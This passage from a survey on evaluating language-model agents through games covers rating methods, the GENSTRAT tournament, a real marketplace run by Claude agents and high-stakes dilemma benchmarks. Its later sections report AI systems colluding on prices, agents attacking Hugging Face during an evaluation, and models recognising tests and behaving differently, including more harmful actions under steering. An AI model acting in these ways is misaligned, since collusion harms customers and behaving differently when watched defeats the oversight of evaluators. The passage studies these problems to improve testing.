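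Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested how far such predictions extend. They first used a method like Mazeika and colleagues' to estimate how each of seven models ranked a set of outcomes, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each model was told that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low.

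A panel of language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. Excluding ties, the panel preferred work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since they preferred pieces written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8 per cent of the time. Models did worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, but developers had probably trained them to avoid these causes, so this effect needn't reflect a general ranking of outcomes.

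These rankings might still guide choices in games, since picking a move is different from writing a better essay, but the evidence from games is also discouraging. The weights that Abels and colleagues elicited from simple giving tasks failed to predict how the same models played. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of consistency tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about.

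The third position fits this evidence best. Models' choices are too orderly to be noise, but the patterns often don't carry over from one format to another. Researchers can therefore measure a disposition without settling whether the model has preferences, if they test it in the context where they intend to use the result.

### What to do when choices are unstable

If an agent's choices change with the wording, the experimenter can report the whole distribution of results. For Model B, that means reporting the cooperation rate under each wording, which ranges from 30 to 70 per cent, instead of the average of 50. The experimenter should write the wordings before seeing any results, or sample them from prompts that users have written. Someone else should check that the wordings mean the same thing, and the experimenter should drop only those that fail a comprehension test. Khan and colleagues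 also recommend registering the design in advance and asking other people to try to break the result.

A modest sample of wordings can support a general statement. If the experimenter draws ten wordings at random from a population and the agent mostly cooperates under all ten, we can be 95 per cent confident that it mostly cooperates under at least 74 per cent of the wordings in that population. This assumes that the experimenter runs each wording enough times to be sure which action is more common.

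A company that will deploy an agent with one fixed prompt can test that exact prompt and doesn't need to average over others. It can keep the model version, temperature and tools the same as in deployment, and vary what will change in use, such as users' messages and the other side's behaviour. The results apply only to that configuration, so the company has to run the test again if it edits the prompt or the provider updates the model.

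The experimenter can also assign a goal and measure capability instead. Model B may cooperate more under wording 2 because it sounds like a team exercise, while wording 1 sounds like a contest. Adding "earn as many points as you can" to both removes this ambiguity. If the agent then picks the action that earns the most points under both wordings, it understood the game and had been filling in the missing goal differently each time. If the rates still differ, the missing goal wasn't the only cause. Either way, the experimenter has to report the choices without a goal separately for each wording.

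## Comparing models and judging what carries over to real use

A company choosing between two agents needs to know which one plays better and whether the difference will hold in real use. Game scores alone don't show which agent plays better, because an agent's score depends on its opponent. For example, an agent that always defects earns 5 points a round against an unconditional cooperator but 1 against another defector.

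### Turning matches into ratings

The simplest fair design is a round robin, in which every model plays every other equally often. Luck matters in many games, so experimenters also have the models play each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. Suppose one seat's cards give a 6-chip advantage, and model A is 1 chip better than model B. A wins by 7 with the good cards and loses by 5 with the bad ones, for an average gain of 1 chip. Both results depend on the same cards, so the pair counts as a single observation when the experimenter calculates a margin of error.

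A rating summarises each model's results in one number. The usual method minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual margins and the rating gaps, with the ratings constrained to add up to zero. In a full round robin, a player's rating is then its total margin divided by the number of players. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1. A's rating is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3, and C's is (−1 − 1)/3 = −2/3.

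| Match | Actual margin | Difference in ratings | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| B against C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A against C | 1 | 5/3 | −2/3 |

No set of ratings could match all of these margins. If A is 2 better than B and B is 1 better than C, a single scale must put A 3 better than C, but A beat C by only 1. In the extreme case of rock-paper-scissors, three players who each stick to a different move all get a rating of zero, although every match has a clear winner. A study should therefore publish the margin for each pair as well as the ratings.

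Ratings also depend on which other models take part. If a copy of C joins the tournament and ties with the original, A's rating stays at 1, B's rises to 0, and C and its copy each get −1/2. B now trails A by 1 instead of 4/3, although the two haven't played any new matches. A developer can therefore shift other models' ratings by entering several similar models.

Experimenters can also fit ratings to wins instead of margins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one player beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first player's rating minus the second's. A player that usually wins 1 chip but sometimes loses 20 does well when rated on wins and badly when rated on margins. If the prompt tells players to maximise their chips, margins are the right measure.

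Margins are a poor measure when both players can gain. Over ten rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma, always defecting beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9, so it gets the higher rating when ratings are based on margins. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two defectors earn 10 each. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat averages 30x + 9(1 − x) points and defection averages 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when x exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) applies this approach to models in a game about a shared risk, treating each model as a strategy in a larger game and studying selection in mixed populations.

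### Famous games and generated games

How informative a rating is depends on the games used to produce it, and famous games are poor tests because their solutions are in the training data. A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may have worked out that defection is the dominant strategy, or it may be repeating a textbook answer. Cooperation may also come from recall, if the model is repeating what people did in published experiments. Changing the story or the payoffs makes recall less useful, but a model may still recognise the game's structure.

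*GENSTRAT* avoids this problem by generating new two-player card games with betting, in which each player has private information and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program uses a single random number to select a deck, hand sizes, betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous moves and special rules, and then writes the rulebook. It rejects a game if, for example, one seat wins more than 65 per cent of the decided deals when both players move at random. It tried 12,351 random numbers and accepted 2,000 games, from which the researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible.

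One of the 50 games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips and puts three chips into the pot. Between two rounds of betting, players can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a chip. The hand with the higher total wins, with a pair of jacks adding 3 points and each king subtracting 3. A model can't have memorised the solution to this game, but it can use what it knows about bluffing from poker, which is the kind of general knowledge the researchers want to measure.

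They describe each game by five measures, which they calculate from simulated play between simple programs.

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| State space | The number of different situations that players can face |
| Temporal contingency | How far the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | How far the comparison between actions depends on who the opponent is |
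| Information | The gain from planning around one's own private cards |
| Precision | The cost of a small departure from the best action |

Temporal contingency measures more than the need to plan. A one-move game in which the player guesses the result of a hidden coin flip would get the highest possible score, although the player has no later moves to plan for.

### The GENSTRAT tournament

Nine models played a round robin in April and May 2026, and the researchers added three newer models in September. Each model's prompt contained the rulebook and an instruction to maximise its expected chips. Every match was a single deal. Models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know whom they were playing. The final data contain 40,412 matches in 20,206 seat-swapped pairs. The ratings below are in chips per game. The margin counts both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, so winning 3 chips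 from an opponent is a margin of 6.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
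| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The ratings reliably separate the models into broad groups, but don't reliably rank them within each group. For example, it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra is better than the next three models. The September models' ratings have wide intervals because each model played only three to five opponents. Fitting the ratings to wins instead of margins changes the order noticeably, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.77.

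The September results also contain a triangle like the one in the worked case. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by an average of 0.84 chips, and Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44. If a single scale described the models' strength, GPT-6 Astra should beat GPT-5.4 by 1.28, but it won by only 0.02. This may be noise, since each average comes from only 80 to 260 paired deals and Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 isn't statistically significant. The averages also don't all cover the same games.

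The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. The researchers defined "hardest" partly by how much the models' results differed, which makes a wider gap likely. But the gap was almost as wide (5.2) on the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, a measure that uses no model results. Larger stakes explain some of the increase. When the researchers adjusted for the size of each game's payoffs, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap instead of 1.7 times.

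A model can get a low rating for reasons other than weak strategy. Much of Llama 3.3's extra loss in games with many possible situations disappears once the analysis accounts for the length of the rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters. The model may have had trouble with the rules themselves. Many of the rulebooks also omitted a detail or contained a small error, but when the researchers reran the most affected games with corrected text, no model moved by more than one rank.

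### Perfect play and weak opponents

In the 27 games that the researchers solved, the five frontier models broke even against an opponent that played the exact equilibrium, and the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. The researchers also scored 66,306 individual decisions by regret, the number of chips an action loses compared with the best action if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no regret 99.1 per cent of the time. The frontier models as a group did so 98 per cent of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93 per cent in the hardest third, though the researchers could score only two of the hardest games. Most of the games that best separate strong models are too large to solve, so researchers can rank models on them only by having the models play each other.

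Equilibrium play can lose chips against a weak opponent. In one three-card game, everyone knows who holds the queen, and the other player's equilibrium strategy includes bluffing often with the jack. GPT-6 Astra worked out this equilibrium and bluffed, but Llama 3.3 always called with the queen, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff. It ranked first overall but had a rating of −0.95 in this game.

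In another test, models played against programs, and the prompt either described the program's full strategy or left it out. Including the strategy raised the models' margins by an average of 0.72 chips per game. In five solved games, GPT-5.4 did about as well as possible when it was told the strategy. When it wasn't, it got 81 per cent of the way from the worst response to the best. A single deal gives a player little chance to learn about its opponent, so these ratings are weak evidence of how well a model would learn from a long negotiation.

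### Predicting games that no model has played

*GENSTRAT*'s most useful test of transfer used the 50 games to predict each model's strength in ten new games from the same generator. The predictions were fixed before the models played those games, and their rank correlation with actual strength was 0.96. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.83.

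The researchers then built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game, a repeated market and a negotiation. Rank correlations with the original ratings ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for the individual games and reached 0.95 for the six together. General ability doesn't seem to fully explain these correlations. LMArena, a public leaderboard of models' general performance, predicted the new results less well than the betting games did, and the betting games still predicted them after the researchers controlled for LMArena scores. But with only ten models, the interval for the correlation after that control is wide, from 0.34 to 1.

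In the negotiation, two players agreed on four terms of a contract, with private values and non-binding messages. The correlation of 0.82 comes mostly from the top two and bottom two models, which were the same in the betting games and the negotiation. Among the six models in between, the rank correlation is only 0.2, and DeepSeek V3.1 negotiated slightly better than two Gemini models that rank well above it in the tournament. The betting games can therefore help a buyer avoid a very weak negotiator but offer little help in choosing between mid-ranked models. They also predicted a model's own earnings better than the total value the two sides created, for which the correlation was 0.54.

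These results are evidence about capability. In a zero-sum game, a player can't gain by helping its opponent, and the prompt gives every model the same goal. So a high rating doesn't show whether a model would keep a promise, or how hard it would push if its user hadn't specified.

### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes much closer to actual use. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In one run of the market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later exchanged those goods.

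Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of that.

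This agrees with the finding from generated games that stronger models bargain better, but nobody first rated the two models in a laboratory bargaining game and used the ratings to predict the price gap. Both models also come from one developer, which ran the experiment on its own staff, and colleagues may bargain more gently than strangers.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, although a larger sample might have detected a small preference. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring prices.

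Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of selling, the price it got or the price it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models. Assigning the instructions at random would test whether they matter.

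In the marketplace, one agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had to infer what items were worth to him from an interview of less than ten minutes. A laboratory game can't reveal this kind of mistake because the experimenter tells the agent the value of every item. The researchers also can't calculate shares of surplus as they would in a laboratory, because the asking price someone gives in an interview may not be the lowest price they would accept.

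### When cooperation raises prices

If competing sellers all keep their prices high, each can gain by undercutting the others, so pricing resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation between sellers harms their customers. *GENSTRAT* cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language models that set prices colluded in this way. A high cooperation score in a laboratory dilemma could therefore be a bad sign in a pricing agent.

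According to *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a paper on evaluating commercial agents, collusive pricing can change with differences in the prompt that seem harmless, which is another reason for a firm to test the exact prompt it will use. The paper also warns that the behaviour researchers attribute to an agent comes partly from the simulated market. For example, if sellers in a simulation can't enter or leave the market, high prices may last longer than they would in a real one.

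### Dilemmas with high stakes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first published in February 2026, puts familiar games into stories about dangerous uses of AI. The researchers took risks involving several parties from a public database of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn them into scenarios for six standard games, leaving 1,535 after filtering. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The model being tested reads the story and picks an action, and the researchers pair the choices of two copies of the same model.

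On average across 15 models, the copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both copies cooperated 47 per cent of the time. This rate ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Five of the models also appear in Affonso's study of repeated games, which used neutral labels and no story.

| Model | Cooperation rate in Affonso's repeated games | Both copies cooperate in the one-shot dilemma stories |
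|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

Cooperation rates in the laboratory games would have been poor predictors of cooperation in the stories. The Gemini models may have cooperated less in the one-shot stories because there was no next round. Gemini 3 Pro also stopped cooperating in Affonso's last round. But the lack of a next round can't explain why the two GPT-5 models cooperated far more in the stories. Something in the stories, such as the danger to other people, probably led them to cooperate more.

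When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time on average. Keeping the story and adding explicit payoffs had a smaller effect in the same direction, raising equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowering choices of the best joint outcome by 10.6. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly changed.

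As with the story about dumping waste in a river, these shifts don't necessarily mean that the models are inconsistent. The story about weapons involves civilians, who don't appear in the payoff table. To predict choices in such situations, an experimenter has to include the consequences that matter there.

The stories describe realistic situations, but the model's task isn't realistic, because it answers a single question and can't ask for more information, negotiate or see the result. Pairing a model with a copy of itself also makes its results look better. When different models were paired, they reached the best joint outcome 6 percentage points less often, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

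Interventions that seem helpful can also fail when both sides respond to them. In the game of chicken, prompts that introduced binding contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, and those that introduced messages raised it to 26 per cent. Models that learned the other side would swerve often went straight, which is the best reply for one player but causes a crash if both do it.

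### Explaining cooperation outside the laboratory

In real incidents, as in laboratory games, several motives can explain the same behavior. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some appeared to sacrifice their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence doesn't show why. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or helped because they shared a goal. They may also have coordinated easily because they were near-copies of one another.

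These explanations lead to different predictions when a copy's reward conflicts with the agent's own. An agent that values the group should still help, while one that helps only because of shared goals should stop. Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that separate such motives, for example by varying whether the other agent will learn about the decision. If nothing else about the other agent changes, a drop in cooperation when the decision is secret suggests that the agent was hoping for something in return.

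Perrault and Wilder applied their designs to frontier models in a simulation where each agent earns credits for completing tasks and spends them on its own computing. The program shuts down any agent that runs out of credits. Different models cooperated for different reasons. The researchers also found that changing the framing or the suggested role could alter behaviour dramatically, so they don't expect any one set of results to predict behaviour well in new settings.

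### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, and it becomes a problem when the model acts differently as a result. Models are especially likely to recognise games as tests, since few users would ask an agent to choose between options J and F for points. Recognition may do little harm in a test of capability if it only makes the model try harder, but it can make a test of disposition useless for predicting how the model will behave in real use.

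A model that recognizes a payoff table as a game theory exercise may give the textbook answer and defect, so recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model look kinder. This could partly explain why models chose the equilibrium so often when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories, although the loss of moral stakes could also explain it. Perrault and Wilder suggest that stated rewards may work partly because training has taught models to score well on what look like evaluations. If so, making a game look less like a test might also weaken the incentive.

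Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in reasoning traces. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read traces from ten models and flag cases where a model recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass it. It flagged 0.34 per cent of the traces overall and no more than 2 per cent of any one model's traces. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, also found that the models rarely mentioned being tested.

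These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment that suggests hidden recognition can affect behaviour. When researchers used a technique called steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to express such awareness, in some cases it became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. The experiment used safety tests rather than games, and steering can also change other things about a model.

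Recognising a test could distort a model's results by an amount that depends on how often recognition happens and how strongly it affects the model's choices. Suppose a model cooperates in 70 per cent of runs. If it recognises the test in 0.34 per cent of runs, its cooperation rate in the others must be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 70. If it recognises the test in 40 per cent of runs and always cooperates when it does, it cooperates in only half of the rest. The 70 per cent figure would then badly overestimate cooperation in actual use.

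A study can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing how much the situation looks like one. One version might present a payoff table, another a supplier's email with the same consequences, and a third the same email with a note that it is part of an evaluation. If the note changes the model's choices, recognising a test probably affects its behaviour. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the plain email as a test too.

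To find out whether a model recognises the game as a test or suspects everything, the experimenter can ask it, in a copy of the conversation, how likely it is that the situation is a test. The experimenter then asks the same question about records of actual use. A model that answers 90 per cent for both is suspicious of everything, while one that answers 90 per cent for the game and 10 per cent for actual use can tell them apart. The question itself may raise suspicion, but it does so in both cases, so the difference between the answers is more informative than either answer alone.
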